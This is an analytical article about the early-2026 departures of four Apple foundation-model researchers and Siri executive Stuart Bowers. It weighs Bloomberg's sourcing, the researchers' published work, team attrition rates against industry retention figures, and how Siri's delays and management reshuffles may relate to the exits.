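# The Departures of Apple AI Researchers and a Siri Executive in Early 2026

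## Bloomberg's report of 30 January 2026 and the teams it concerned

On 30 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that within a few weeks Apple had lost at least four artificial intelligence researchers and Stuart Bowers, one of the most senior executives working on its voice assistant Siri. The researchers, Yinfei Yang, Haoxuan You, Bailin Wang and Zirui Wang, came from the group that builds the AI models behind Apple's software features. Apple was already late with a promised overhaul of Siri, and earlier that month it had announced that it would base its next models on Google's.

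Yang left to start a company. Haoxuan You joined Meta's superintelligence research group. Bailin Wang also went to Meta, to work on the recommendation systems that choose which posts and videos users see. Zirui Wang and Bowers joined Google DeepMind, which was helping Apple build the models for the new Siri.

Bloomberg Law's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026) is time-stamped 30 January, 6:53 pm UTC. Some accounts date the news to early February because of reprints such as The Star's *Apple loses more AI researchers and a Siri executive in latest departures*, which ran in Malaysia on 2 February. Miller's *Apple loses more AI researchers, Siri exec to Google and Meta*, a summary on the news site 9to5Mac, appeared on 30 January and credited the story to Mark Gurman, Bloomberg's Apple reporter.

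### Unnamed sources and the public record

Bloomberg relied on "people familiar with the matter" for the moves of Yang, Haoxuan You and Bailin Wang. These people asked for anonymity because nobody had announced the moves. In the text that The Star reprinted, Bloomberg states without attribution that Zirui Wang and Bowers left and where they went. The same people were presumably the source, but a reader can't check that.

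Spokespeople for Apple, Google and Meta declined to comment to Bloomberg. But AppleInsider, a news site devoted to Apple, reported that the company did not dispute the departures, which is weaker than confirming them, and that it restated its investment in AI research. The article names no spokesperson and quotes no statement, so it's hard to tell how much Apple told the site.

Bloomberg reported that Bowers was joining Google DeepMind but did not say what he would work on. AppleInsider and Miller both repeated the story and added that he would work on Gemini, Google's family of foundation models. Gemini is a reasonable guess for someone joining that laboratory.

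Yang's exit has the best public support. Fast Company Middle East's *This new AI model thinks in images, not just words* identifies Yang as a former Apple researcher and co-founder of Elorian, a start-up whose models are meant to reason about images directly instead of first describing them in words. The other founder, Andrew Dai, had spent 14 years at Google Brain and DeepMind. Elorian launched publicly on 9 April 2026 with $55 million in funding and a valuation of $300 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026). The anonymous sources were therefore right on this one point, about ten weeks before the launch.

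The public evidence on Bailin Wang weakly contradicts Bloomberg's report. On 2 February, Wang's personal website still described Wang as an Apple researcher working on the pretraining of foundation models (the first and longest stage of their training). But the newest item on the site dated from July 2025, and people often don't update such pages for months after changing jobs, so I would put little weight on it against Bloomberg's specific account.

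Other parts of the story don't depend on anonymous sources. Apple announced its AI management in a December 2025 press release and announced the Google agreement jointly with Google (2026) on 12 January. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, defended the choice of Google on a call with analysts the day before Bloomberg's article appeared.

### What the two groups make

Siri is the voice assistant that people use on iPhones and other Apple devices to set timers, send messages or ask about the weather. Apple Intelligence, which Apple announced in June 2024, is a wider set of AI features in the company's operating systems. On its privacy page for these features, Apple describes "a system of generative AI models" for everyday tasks such as rewriting emails, summarising missed messages and generating images.

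The underlying technology is the foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, such as answering questions or summarising text. Apple calls its family of these models Apple Foundation Models, or AFM, and the AFM team builds them. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a technical report from Apple, describes two of them. One has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is small enough to run on the device. The other runs on Apple's servers and has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each piece of text passes through only some parts of the network.

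In January 2026, how much a spoken request involved these models depended on the request. Speech must first be converted to text, either on the device or on Apple's servers, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. The Siri settings show which. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, describes an experiment in which researchers monitored the network traffic of a Mac with Apple Intelligence switched on. The question "What time is it?" stayed on the Mac, while a question about the weather opened two outside connections, one to a speech recognition server and one to Apple's search service. Siri also sends context with the words. CyberScoop reported that Siri answers a weather question partly by listing the weather apps on the device, and that it sends location data with every request.

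Neither of those servers is part of Private Cloud Compute, the system on which Apple runs its larger foundation model. The old Siri could therefore answer a simple weather question without using the AFM team's server model. The team's work was more visible in the writing and summarising features, whose requests follow a different route.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) traced that route in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* by taking apart Apple's software and asking the Notes app to summarise a text. One background program receives the request, and a second determines whether a model on the device can handle it. If not, a third checks that the server is running approved software, encrypts the request and sends it through an outside relay. The relay sees the user's internet address but can't read the request, and it hides the address from the server. The server reads the request,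 and Apple's design requires it to delete the data after answering. Users aren't told which model handled the request and have no setting to keep all processing on the device.

On the version of macOS that Dittmar and colleagues tested, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the device, while summarising an email or turning text into a list went to the server. This split may vary, since Apple's privacy page gives proofreading as an example of something that may go to the server. Dittmar and colleagues found the same server model in every experiment from December 2025 to early March 2026, so the Google agreement had not yet changed the model handling these requests when the researchers left.

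The new Siri was supposed to have language models built into it. MacRumors' *LLM Siri With 'World Knowledge' Search Feature Coming in Early 2026* (2025) described a design with a planner that interprets what the user says or types, a search system that looks through the web and the device, and a summariser that composes the answer. If someone asked when a friend's flight lands, the planner would identify the need for a flight number from a message and an arrival time from the web, the search system would fetch both, and the summariser would put them into a sentence.

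Bowers worked near the front of this chain. In 2025 he took on a larger role working on how Siri figures out its response to a user, which sounds a lot like the planner, though Bloomberg doesn't use the word for his work. MacStories' *Trying to Make Sense of the Rumored, Gemini-Powered Siri Overhaul* quotes an earlier Bloomberg report that Gemini would handle both the planner and the summariser, while some other Siri features would stay on Apple's own models. If that was still the plan in January, Bowers was managing a part of Siri that was about to run on Google's technology, and the AFM researchers were on the team whose models would be replaced there.

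### Reporting lines on the day

Both groups came under Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software:

- **Models:** Federighi → Amar Subramanya, vice president of AI → Zhifeng Chen, head of the AFM team → the AFM team, including the four researchers until they left.
- **Siri:** Federighi → Mike Rockwell, head of Siri → Stuart Bowers, until he left.

In its press release of 1 December 2025, Apple (2025) stated that Subramanya would report to Federighi and lead Apple Foundation Models, machine learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. Bloomberg placed Chen under Subramanya and Bowers under Rockwell. The link between Rockwell and Federighi is partly an inference from the press release, which credits Federighi with overseeing the work on a more personalised Siri, and from Rockwell's role running that work.

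These reporting lines were recent and do not look permanent. Subramanya had been at Apple for about two months, and the AFM team had lost its previous leader, Ruoming Pang, to Meta the summer before. In November 2026, AppleInsider's *Siri AI chief may step down as more Apple departures are rumored* (2026) relayed a report that Rockwell was considering giving up the Siri job. Rechsteiner's *Bericht* (2026), a Swiss account of the same report, added that Rockwell's duties might pass to Subramanya and another manager, Sebastien Marineau.

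Bloomberg's article loosely describes "the recent departures" as coming from the AFM team. The chart shows that this fits the four researchers but not Bowers, who was on the other branch, so a grievance among model builders was not necessarily his.

### Bloomberg's explanation

Bloomberg presented the exits as a sign of continued turbulence in Apple's AI division. It cited the 2025 reorganisation, the repeated delays to Siri and the muted reception of Apple Intelligence, but gave most weight to staff discontent over Google, saying that Apple's decision to use the company's models had "rankled staff". Apple was preparing two versions of Siri, a near-term update that could draw on personal data and a chatbot-style overhaul for later in the year, and both would run on models developed by Google's team. Apple would keep using its own models for on-device Apple Intelligence features, and Bloomberg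 thought it was unlikely to depend on outside partners indefinitely.

Bloomberg's article attributes "many exits" over the previous six months, well over a dozen in all, to the decision to outsource. It does not individually attribute any of the five new exits to that decision, and it quotes nobody who left. It gives no source for its claim about motives, but it does for its claims about where Yang, Haoxuan You and Bailin Wang went.

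The researchers' destinations reveal little about why they left. Two of the five went to Google DeepMind, which makes a protest against Google's technology unlikely but would make sense if they wanted to follow the work to where it was now being done. A move to Meta could equally reflect disappointment with Apple or a better offer. Yang's reasons could be different again, since someone who wants to build a new kind of visual model may leave even a contented team to do it. The Fast Company article reports that Dai left Google partly because there was too little computing power for research on visual reasoning, but it gives no reason for Yang's departure from Apple.

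AppleInsider rejected the premise, arguing that Apple's turnover was roughly average for Silicon Valley and that the exits did not point to disruption in the plans for Siri. It said that Apple puts finished products ahead of open-ended research, so some researchers will always prefer to work elsewhere, and that rivals can outbid Apple for individuals but cannot match its reach across hundreds of millions of devices. This is a fair caution against assuming that every resignation reflects a problem at the company. But the article gives no turnover figures for Apple or any other company, and whether a handful of exits is ordinary depends on the size of the team and the roles of those who left.

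## What the departing staff worked on and how much of the team they were

According to Apple's research papers, Haoxuan You and Yinfei Yang worked on models that can interpret images, and Zirui Wang led the later stages of training for Apple's main language models. Much less is public about the fourth researcher, Bailin Wang, or about Stuart Bowers's work on Siri. Five people is a tiny loss for a company of Apple's size, but the group that trained its models was small and had already lost several of its leaders.

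### The researchers' models

The researchers You, Yang and Zirui Wang all worked on multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, here text and images. A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers. To let it read a picture, engineers add an image encoder, which is a second network that converts the picture into numbers, and a connector, which puts those numbers into the same form as text tokens. The language model can then process the picture much as it would text.

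*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes 2025 models that normally convert an image into 144 tokens, or only nine in a fast mode for tasks that need just a rough impression. One use is adding an event to the calendar when someone points an iPhone at a flyer, which requires the model to find the date and place in the printed text.

Haoxuan You's best-documented work for Apple began during an internship from Columbia University. *Ferret* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that connects words with places in a picture. A user can mark a point, a box or a freehand scribble and ask what is there, which researchers call referring. The model can also give the location of an object it mentions, which is called grounding. Haoxuan You was joint first author, and Yang and Zirui Wang were among the co-authors.

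Ferret handles locations partly as ordinary text. When it mentions a dog, it follows the word with four numbers that give the corners of a box around the dog. Boxes work badly for irregular shapes, since two overlapping objects can have almost the same box. So when a user draws a shape, Ferret also samples 512 points inside it. In each of two rounds, it keeps a quarter of the points and merges in information from their neighbours. The language model then receives the visual features of the remaining 32 points alongside the coordinates.

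The team trained Ferret on about 1.1 million examples. On the team's own test of referring and grounding in conversation, Ferret beat the best earlier model by 20.4% on average. Ferret used Vicuna, an openly available language model, so Ferret was a research project and not one of the Apple Foundation Models.

In *MM1*, McKinzie, Gan and colleagues (2024) used language models that Apple had trained itself. To find out which design choices matter most in a multimodal model, they changed one component at a time in a small version, then scaled up the best recipe to 30 billion parameters. Image resolution mattered most. Increasing it from 224 to 336 pixels a side raised scores by about 3%, while doubling the size of the image encoder usually added less than 1%, and the type of connector made little difference.

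Training on captioned images helped the model answer questions without examples in the prompt, and training on web pages that mix text with pictures helped it learn from a few examples when the prompt included them. The finished model could read a coffee machine's menus, look at a photo of its buttons and pick the one for a six-ounce cup.

Yang, one of MM1's two senior authors, helped start the project and set its direction. Zirui Wang also helped start it and worked with Ruoming Pang and others on the underlying language models. Like MM1, the models Apple shipped in 2025 use 144 tokens per image and can split a detailed picture into five smaller images. These similarities suggest that the research was close to the product, though they don't prove that the later models came from MM1.

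In July 2024, Apple published its first report on the main models, also titled *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. It groups contributors by type of work and lists Zirui Wang as "post-train lead". Post-training turns a model that can only continue a text into one that follows instructions. The team first trains the model on example answers. Then the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and further training makes it more likely to write the kind people prefer.

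Yang, You and Bailin Wang are not among the 2024 contributors. All four researchers are listed in the 2025 report, which covers the generation in which Apple added image understanding. But that report lists nearly 400 people in random order and without roles, so it shows only that the four contributed.

The best evidence of what Bailin Wang worked on is Wang's personal website, which described the job as pretraining. In that stage, Apple trained its server model on 13.4 trillion tokens of text using 8,192 specialised chips. It is not known which part of that work Wang did.

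### Bowers's work on Siri and the car

Bowers was a manager, and neither report lists him as a contributor. Bloomberg's article, as reprinted in The Star, describes him as a former "top leader" on Apple's failed self-driving car project. He then became one of the managers responsible for turning Siri around. According to AppleInsider, John Giannandrea, Apple's AI chief until 2025, once ran both Siri and the car project. That may explain how Bowers came to work on Siri.

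In 2025, Bowers took on the job of working out how Siri should respond to requests. If someone says, "Tell Anna I'll be late," Siri has to recognize the words before it can choose whether to send a message or call, which Anna to contact, which app to use, whether to ask how late, and whether to read the message back before sending it. "How late is the pharmacy open?" also contains the word "late" but needs a web search. Good writing from the underlying model doesn't help if Siri picks the wrong action.

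The old Siri made such choices with a system that Apple had built up in layers as it added features. MacRumors' *Apple's Real AI Crisis Isn't Siri* (2025) reports that Apple was developing a replacement built entirely on a large language model.

With a language model, engineers can teach many of these decisions by example. The 2025 report describes how Apple did this for its own models. A person types a request in a test environment with realistic data, and the model tries to fulfil it by calling a series of tools (software functions). If the model makes a mistake, the person goes back to that step, corrects it and continues. Apple then trains on the corrected sequence. Bowers's responsibilities and the AFM team's work probably overlapped in this area, though how closely he worked with the modellers is not public.

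### Counting the authors of MM1

The author list of MM1 gives a rough measure of the loss. The paper has 32 authors, and its appendix states what each did. The table marks those whom the press had reported as working elsewhere by the end of January 2026.

| Part in MM1 | Reported to have left | No reported exit |
|---|---|---|
| First authors | Brandon McKinzie | Zhe Gan |
| Core authors | Bowen Zhang | Jean-Philippe Fauconnier, Sam Dodge, Philipp Dufter, Dhruti Shah, Xianzhi Du, Peter Grasch |
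| Underlying language models | Tom Gunter, Nan Du, Mark Lee, Zirui Wang, Ruoming Pang | Xiang Kong, Aonan Zhang, Jianyu Wang, Chong Wang, Tao Lei, Sam Wiseman, Guoli Yin |
| Data, evaluation and other parts | Floris Weers | Futang Peng, Haotian Zhang, Anton Belyi, Karanjeet Singh, Doug Kang, Ankur Jain, Hongyu Hè, Max Schwarzer |
| Senior authors | Yinfei Yang | Alexander Toshev |

In total, nine of the 32, or 28%, left in the 22 months after the paper appeared. Only two of the nine, Yang and Zirui Wang, belong to the January group.

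The losses were heaviest among the twelve people who trained the underlying language models, five of whom had left. McKinzie and colleagues also credit Gan, Bowen Zhang, Zirui Wang, Pang and Yang with starting the project, and all of them except Gan had left.

The share is similar for the 2024 foundation-model report, which lists 37 people under "Foundation Models". Nine of them, or 24%, had reportedly left by January 2026. The report marks four people as leads: Pang overall, Gunter for pretraining, Zirui Wang for post-training, and Chong Wang for inference efficiency (making the finished model run faster and with less computing power). After Zirui Wang left, Chong Wang was the only one of the four not reported to have left.

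An author list can include interns and people from neighbouring teams, though, and it leaves out anyone who joined later, such as Bailin Wang. Authors with "no reported exit" may have left without a journalist writing about it, so the true share could be higher than 28%. The figure could also overstate departures across the team, because reporters and recruiters notice people who have written well-known papers. MM1's authors may therefore be more likely than their colleagues to receive outside offers and to make the news when they accept one.

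### How many people left

In early August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Apple had lost around a dozen AI staff to rivals since January, and named nine of them. Reports in the following months added more names.

| Reported | Who left | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Ruoming Pang, Mark Lee, Tom Gunter, Bowen Zhang, Shuang Ma | Meta |
| August 2025 | Brandon McKinzie, Dian Ang Yap | OpenAI |
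| August 2025 | Liutong Zhou | Cohere |
| August 2025 | Floris Weers | An unnamed start-up |
| By September 2025 | Frank Chu, Jian Zhang | Meta |
| September 2025 | John Peebles, Nan Du | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Zhao Meng | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Ke Yang | Meta |
| January 2026 | Haoxuan You, Bailin Wang | Meta |
| January 2026 | Zirui Wang, Stuart Bowers | Google DeepMind |
| January 2026 | Yinfei Yang | Own start-up |

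Several of these people were not on the AFM team. Jian Zhang led a small group of robotics researchers. The American Bazaar reported that the group had already lost Mario Srouji to the aircraft maker Archer Aviation in April. According to 9to5Mac's summary of the September exits, Chu had led AI teams for cloud infrastructure, training and search. Ke Yang ran the group building web search for Siri, and had held that post for only a few weeks when Bloomberg published *Apple's Head of ChatGPT-Like AI Search Effort to Leave for Meta* (2025).

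Bloomberg reported that the AFM team had lost roughly ten people, including Pang, by early September. That is consistent with the eleven named departures, which comprise eight team members in the Financial Times article plus Peebles, Du and Meng. The four January exits bring the total to fifteen in about a year.

In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple had lost "well over a dozen" AI researchers in six months. The reports after the Financial Times article name only ten people besides Bowers, and some of those were managers, so Bloomberg must have counted people it didn't name or some who left around the end of July. Together, the two newspaper counts suggest that Apple lost at least 25 or so AI staff in thirteen months. The total is approximate because the periods overlap by about a week and the Financial Times counted staff, while Bloomberg counted researchers.

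### The size of the team

Whether that is a lot depends on how big the team originally was, and three very different figures have been reported.

People familiar with the team told the Financial Times that the core foundation-models group had about 50 to 60 members, the smallest estimate of its size. The 2024 report lists 37 names under "Foundation Models", which makes this estimate plausible for a group that was still growing a year later.

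A figure of about 100 people for the team Pang ran at Apple dates from July 2025, when *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree* (Gurman, 2025) reported that he was leaving. Some retellings mistakenly say that he took about 100 engineers with him to Meta. By August the Financial Times could name four other members of the team who had gone there. The gap between 100 and 50 to 60 is too large for a month of resignations to explain, so the smaller figure probably covers only the core of the team.

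The largest figure comes from AppleInsider, which tried to list Apple's AI researchers from their published papers. It gave up after about 4 of the 96 pages of Apple's research listings, when it had nearly 200 names. These people work across all of Apple's AI research, and many would never have trained a foundation model. Multiplying 200 by 24 to cover all 96 pages would overcount, because the same people write many papers.

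The attrition rate is the number of people who leave in a period divided by the team's size, before counting replacements. The table uses 13 exits, the lowest reading of "well over a dozen". The last column counts only the seven AFM team members whose exits the press reported between September and January.

| Team size | Who it covers | Rate with 13 exits | Rate with 7 named AFM exits |
|---|---|---|---|
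| 50 to 60 | Core AFM team | about 24% | about 13% |
| About 100 | The team Pang ran | 13% | 7% |
| Nearly 200 | Authors across Apple's AI research | under 7% | – |

The 24% figure divides exits from a whole division by the size of the AFM team, one group within it, so it is too high if, as seems likely, some of Bloomberg's 13 or more people worked outside that team. The last column counts only reported departures from the AFM team, so its rates are minimums. The team's six-month departure rate was probably between 7% and 24%, and 13% is a reasonable middle estimate.

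None of these rates includes hires. A team of 55 that lost 13 people and hired two to replace each one would end the period with 68.

### The case for ordinary turnover

AppleInsider has made the fullest case that the departures were not unusual. In its article on the restructuring of Apple's AI teams, it argued that about a dozen notable exits are few compared with the hundreds of people who publish research at Apple. Many of the senior people had been there for six years or more, which AppleInsider considers a normal time to move on. It wrote that junior AI staff may change jobs as often as every nine months, and added that nobody outside the company knows how quickly Apple replaces people.

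AppleInsider has not been consistent about how serious the turnover is. In August 2025 it warned that the loss of about a dozen engineers could make it harder to ship the improved Siri in 2026. Its restructuring article then said that outsiders couldn't tell whether the turnover was beyond the norm for Apple or the industry. By the January exits, it was calling the turnover average. Haoxuan You, who was still at Columbia when the Ferret paper came out in October 2023, doesn't fit the six-year pattern.

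The claim can be tested against published retention figures that the venture capital firm SignalFire compiled from its own database, which SignalFire (2025) describes as tracking more than 650 million professionals and 80 million organisations. Fortune (2025) reported the retention rates as 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) defines retention as the share of new employees still at the company at the end of their second year. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* adds that the sample consists of people who joined between 2021 and early 2023.

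If people leave at a steady pace, Meta's two-year retention rate of 64% corresponds to losing almost 11% of the group every six months, since keeping 89.4% in each of four six-month periods leaves 64%. The same calculation gives six-month losses of between 9% and 10% for OpenAI, 6% for DeepMind and a little over 5% for Anthropic.

On this scale, an AFM team that lost 24% of its staff in six months would have lost people more than twice as fast as Meta. A 13% loss over the same period would be slightly worse than Meta's rate, and a 7% loss would be close to DeepMind's. AppleInsider's conclusion is defensible only towards the lower end of the range.

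The author lists allow a closer comparison because they also follow a fixed group of people over time. Of MM1's 32 authors, 72% had no reported exit after 22 months, which at the same pace would be about 70% after two years. For the 37 people in the 2024 report's foundation-model group, the figure is about 69%. Both figures fall between OpenAI's and DeepMind's, which supports AppleInsider's claim, but just three unreported exits would put the MM1 group below Meta.

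SignalFire's numbers are only a rough comparison. They cover whole companies, while the AFM team was a group of specialists whom rivals wanted. They also cover people hired by early 2023, and for most of them, the first two years after hiring ended before Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025. Normal turnover at AI laboratories may have been higher when these people left Apple.

Later data suggest that rivals were also struggling to keep staff. Fortune (2026) published figures from the data company Zeki on how many researchers and advanced engineers each laboratory hired for every one who left. At Google DeepMind the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's ratios for 2025 were 3 for Meta, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported a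 slightly lower figure for Meta from SignalFire, with two engineers hired for each one who left over the year to August 2025. Without Apple's hiring numbers, the AFM team can't be compared with these laboratories, and it could have grown despite high attrition.

Other AI companies also lost senior people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. At Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, four co-founders left within a year.

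Google had a far larger research staff to draw on than Apple, whose team had 50 to 100 people. In about seven months, Apple's team lost its overall lead and the people who had led pretraining and post-training. Aaron Sines, a recruiter, told the Financial Times he estimated that only one or two thousand people in the world have real experience of building foundation models, though recruiters have an interest in making talent sound scarce. The loss of three of the team's four technical leads looks unusual for an AI laboratory at the time, although the total number of departures looks fairly ordinary.

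## Siri's delays and the changes of leadership

When the five left, the Siri upgrade that Apple had promised for early 2025 was about a year late, and Apple had replaced most of the managers responsible for it. There is good evidence that this made the AFM team unhappy by the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence that it caused the January exits.

### Three target dates

Apple announced the new Siri in June 2024. Gurman's article *Apple’s latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags* says the assistant was due by early 2025 and would draw on personal data, respond to what was on the screen and let users control apps precisely by voice. MacTechNews' *Bloomberg*, a German summary of a later Gurman article, says the product Apple presented that June was an early concept.

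The Siri team had not yet settled on the basic technology. One option was a pair of language models nicknamed Mini Mouse and Mighty Mouse, the technology news site The Information reported in April 2025. The small model would run on the phone and set alarms, while the large one would run on servers and do harder jobs, such as booking a car to the user's next meeting. Siri's leaders then chose a single large model on servers, although Apple had earlier moved most of Siri's software onto the phone for privacy. More changes of plan followed, and some frustrated staff left Apple.

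In March 2025 Apple postponed the features, saying that the work was taking longer than it had thought. It expected to release them "in the coming year", according to MacRumors' *Vision Pro Creator Taking Over Siri After Apple Intelligence Setbacks*, and later clarified that this meant 2026. In interviews that June, Craig Federighi said that the first version of the design had worked, but not reliably enough, so Apple was moving to a second. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported high error rates in internal tests, which is consistent with his explanation. It also cited a New York Times report that Apple had only about 50,000 ageing graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models.

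Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) cited the blogger John Gruber, who argued that Apple had broken a long record of promoting products only when they were ready.

Apple's new internal target for the Siri features was March 2026, with the iOS 26.4 update. On 11 February 2026, twelve days after the report of the exits, Gurman reported that Apple now planned to spread the features over later updates, possibly iOS 26.5 in May and iOS 27 in September. Siri sometimes misunderstood requests or took too long to handle them. It cut off people who spoke quickly, and it sometimes passed requests to ChatGPT that it should have handled itself.

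The feature most likely to be delayed was Siri's search of personal data, which would let someone ask Siri to find and play a podcast that a friend had mentioned in an old message. Commands that chain several actions, such as finding a photo, editing it and sending it, were also behind schedule. Apple was considering labelling the personal-data feature a "preview", as it does with unfinished software.

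Apple declined to comment. It had never publicly promised a release date more specific than 2026, and it had repeated that timeframe in its December press release, so the delay missed only an internal target. The rebuilt Siri reached users that September as a beta.

### Who was in charge

| When | State of the new Siri | Change of management |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Apple postpones it | Siri moves from John Giannandrea to Mike Rockwell |
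| April 2025 | In development | Robotics moves from Giannandrea to John Ternus, then head of hardware |
| July 2025 | In development | Ruoming Pang leaves, and Zhifeng Chen takes over the AFM team |
| December 2025 | Test versions have recently been very slow | Apple announces Giannandrea's retirement and Amar Subramanya's hiring |
| February 2026 | Bloomberg reports a slip past iOS 26.4 | None reported |

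The first of these changes came out of a crisis meeting in early 2025. MacTechNews reports that Jeff Williams, then chief operating officer, opened the meeting, and Federighi, Giannandrea and Rockwell attended but Tim Cook did not. According to 董's *秘密会议、高管出局、押注谷歌Gemini*, a Chinese summary of the same Gurman article, the executives decided that Apple's AI problems were cultural and organisational as well as technical. Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset, volunteered to fix them. He wanted to run all of Apple's AI and report to Cook, but Federighi insisted that he take only Siri and report to Federighi.

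Rockwell considered dropping the project over this but accepted in the end, according to IT之家's *古尔曼：苹果高层一场秘密会议后，重塑AI、Siri战略就此发生大转弯* (2026). The account dates from June 2026, so the people involved had had more than a year to polish their version of events.

MacRumors, citing Bloomberg, wrote in March 2025 that Cook had "lost confidence" in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products. *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief* (Gurman, 2025) reports that Rockwell then replaced much of Siri's management with deputies from the Vision Pro team. Robby Walker, the previous head of Siri, had told staff at a meeting that the situation was "ugly" and "embarrassing". The Decoder reports that Rockwell had already been openly frustrated with Walker over a project for voice control on the Vision Pro, and that colleagues saw Walker as hesitant. Walker left Apple in October.

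By late April, Giannandrea had lost hundreds of engineers to other executives that year. Some employees mocked the AI and machine learning (AI/ML) group as "AI/MLess".

The AFM team stayed under Giannandrea at first. In July 2025, Gurman reported that it answered to Daphne Luong, one of Giannandrea's top deputies. Most of the team's engineers had reported directly to Pang, but after Pang left that month, Chen was to have several managers under him, each with their own engineers. People close to the team named four possible managers, including Zirui Wang.

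In December, Apple moved the team again, to Subramanya under Federighi. Subramanya had come from Microsoft. Before that, he spent 16 years at Google, where he led engineering for the Gemini assistant. The rest of Giannandrea's organisation, including search and AI infrastructure, went to Sabih Khan, the new chief operating officer, and Eddy Cue, the head of services. Giannandrea stayed on as an adviser until the spring. According to Gurman (2025), in *Apple rocked by executive departures*, Apple had been phasing him out since March, but an earlier exit would have looked like a public admission of a problem.

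In early July 2025, an AFM researcher's chain of command ran from Pang to Luong to Giannandrea to Cook. By January 2026, everyone between the researchers and the chief executive had changed. This suggests that Luong lost operational control over the models, though Apple's press release does not mention her.

### How this could lead people to resign

According to AppleInsider's summary of a July 2025 article in The Information, Pang's team believed in early 2025 that a Siri built on its language model could be ready by April. The team had built a version that could hold a conversation and complete tasks. AppleInsider gives conflicting accounts of Giannandrea's reaction, reporting both that the version failed to impress him and that he called it the "future of the company". In March, Apple announced the Siri delay without consulting Pang's team or telling it what was wrong.

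This reported account comes from anonymous sources and reflects the modellers' side. AppleInsider reasonably warns that people who talk to journalists may have motives of their own.

The reasons this would matter to a researcher are partly inferred. Suppose Siri plays the wrong podcast. The language model may have misread the request, the search through old messages may have returned the wrong message, or the podcast app may have mishandled the command. Different teams were responsible for these parts, and after March 2025 the Siri and model teams worked under different senior executives. Researchers who don't know which part failed can't fix their own or show that the fault was elsewhere.

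A dispute over blame followed. Managers told the AFM team that the March reshuffle was about Siri, not the models, but the Siri team then began to consider other companies' models, which suggested otherwise. MacRumors reported that Federighi told a joint meeting of the software and AI teams in the autumn that he was dissatisfied with the pace of progress, and that some AFM members took this as criticism of their work. He took charge of the AFM team about two months later.

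Gurman wrote in July 2025 that the talks about outside models had hurt the team's morale and that several engineers had told colleagues they planned to leave. AppleInsider's summary of The Information's reporting also describes a demoralised group in which some people were considering leaving.

Pang had recruited many of the team from other technology companies. AppleInsider, citing The Information, reported that more than half of Chen's team came from Google and that some people expected several of them to leave once Giannandrea had stepped down. Nobody has reported that a particular person left for this reason.

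A manager can matter a great deal to researchers by arguing for their team's share of computing power and its freedom to publish. The AFM team's freedom to publish was in dispute in early 2025, when it wanted to release several models as open source so that outsiders could use and improve them. Federighi opposed this, according to Tilley and Ma, two reporters at The Information. A release would have shown Apple's progress, but also how badly the models' performance fell when Apple shrank them to fit on iPhones.

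By December, Federighi ran the whole group, and Pang, to whom he had written about the plan, was at Meta. heise online's *Federighi and Apple's AI Ambitions* reports that some employees feared Federighi would be more cautious and rely more on partners. Researchers who cared about open publication probably expected less support than before.

Only inference connects the team's unhappiness to these five resignations. The explanation fits Zirui Wang most easily, as a senior member of the team who had worked with Pang for years. But the evidence is mixed even for Zirui Wang, who may have been promoted under the new structure. Almost nothing is known about how the changes affected Yang, Haoxuan You or Bailin Wang.

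The changes of leadership explain Stuart Bowers's departure least well. He worked on Siri, and his role grew in 2025 while Rockwell was replacing managers there with his own people. He may still have been unhappy with the reorganisation, but not because he had lost work.

### Whether the exits caused the delays

Departures may also have slowed the work, though most came too late to have caused the March 2025 postponement. Tom Gunter left in June 2025 and Pang in July, and most of the other named staff left later still. The exception is the Siri staff who, according to The Information, left because of the changes of technical plan. Their absence may have made the delay worse, but the indecision came first and is enough to explain both the delay and their frustration.

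It is harder to tell whether the departures contributed to the slip reported in February 2026. Gurman reported that test versions of the new Siri were so sluggish in late 2025 that people working on it expected a delay of months. If the departures happened in January, as Bloomberg's "recent weeks" implies, they can't have caused the underlying problem.

The departures could still have made the delay worse. Apple kept its March target into January, then abandoned it because of problems found in testing during the same few weeks that Bowers left. Some of these problems, such as Siri handing requests to ChatGPT unnecessarily, were close to his job, which was to work out how Siri should respond. Losing the manager responsible at that point can't have helped, but faults found in January or February were probably in the software before he left.

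The departures of summer and autumn 2025 came too late to have caused the first delay, but they could have contributed to the second. Pang, Gunter and several colleagues had left before the slow builds of late 2025, and the new Siri relied on Apple's foundation models, which by then included technology from Google's Gemini team. In December, Gurman warned that the loss of AI staff could hamper Apple's efforts to catch up.

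However, nobody has reported a direct link. The February article attributes the problems to the complexity of building on an entirely new architecture, and suggests that Apple's strict privacy rules may have slowed the personal-data features. The reported faults are also inconclusive. Slow answers could come from an inefficient model, which would point to the AFM team, but they could also come from the search for personal data or from the servers. Cutting off fast speakers is more likely a fault in the speech software.

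The people who left in January had gone before the news of the February slip, so it did not cause their departures. Anyone who had seen the late-2025 builds could have guessed that another delay was coming, but it is not known whether any of the four researchers had seen them. Most likely, a failed plan led to a delay and a reshuffle, these helped to drive out some of the model builders, and their absence may then have slowed the second attempt.

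### Rockwell under Federighi and Ternus

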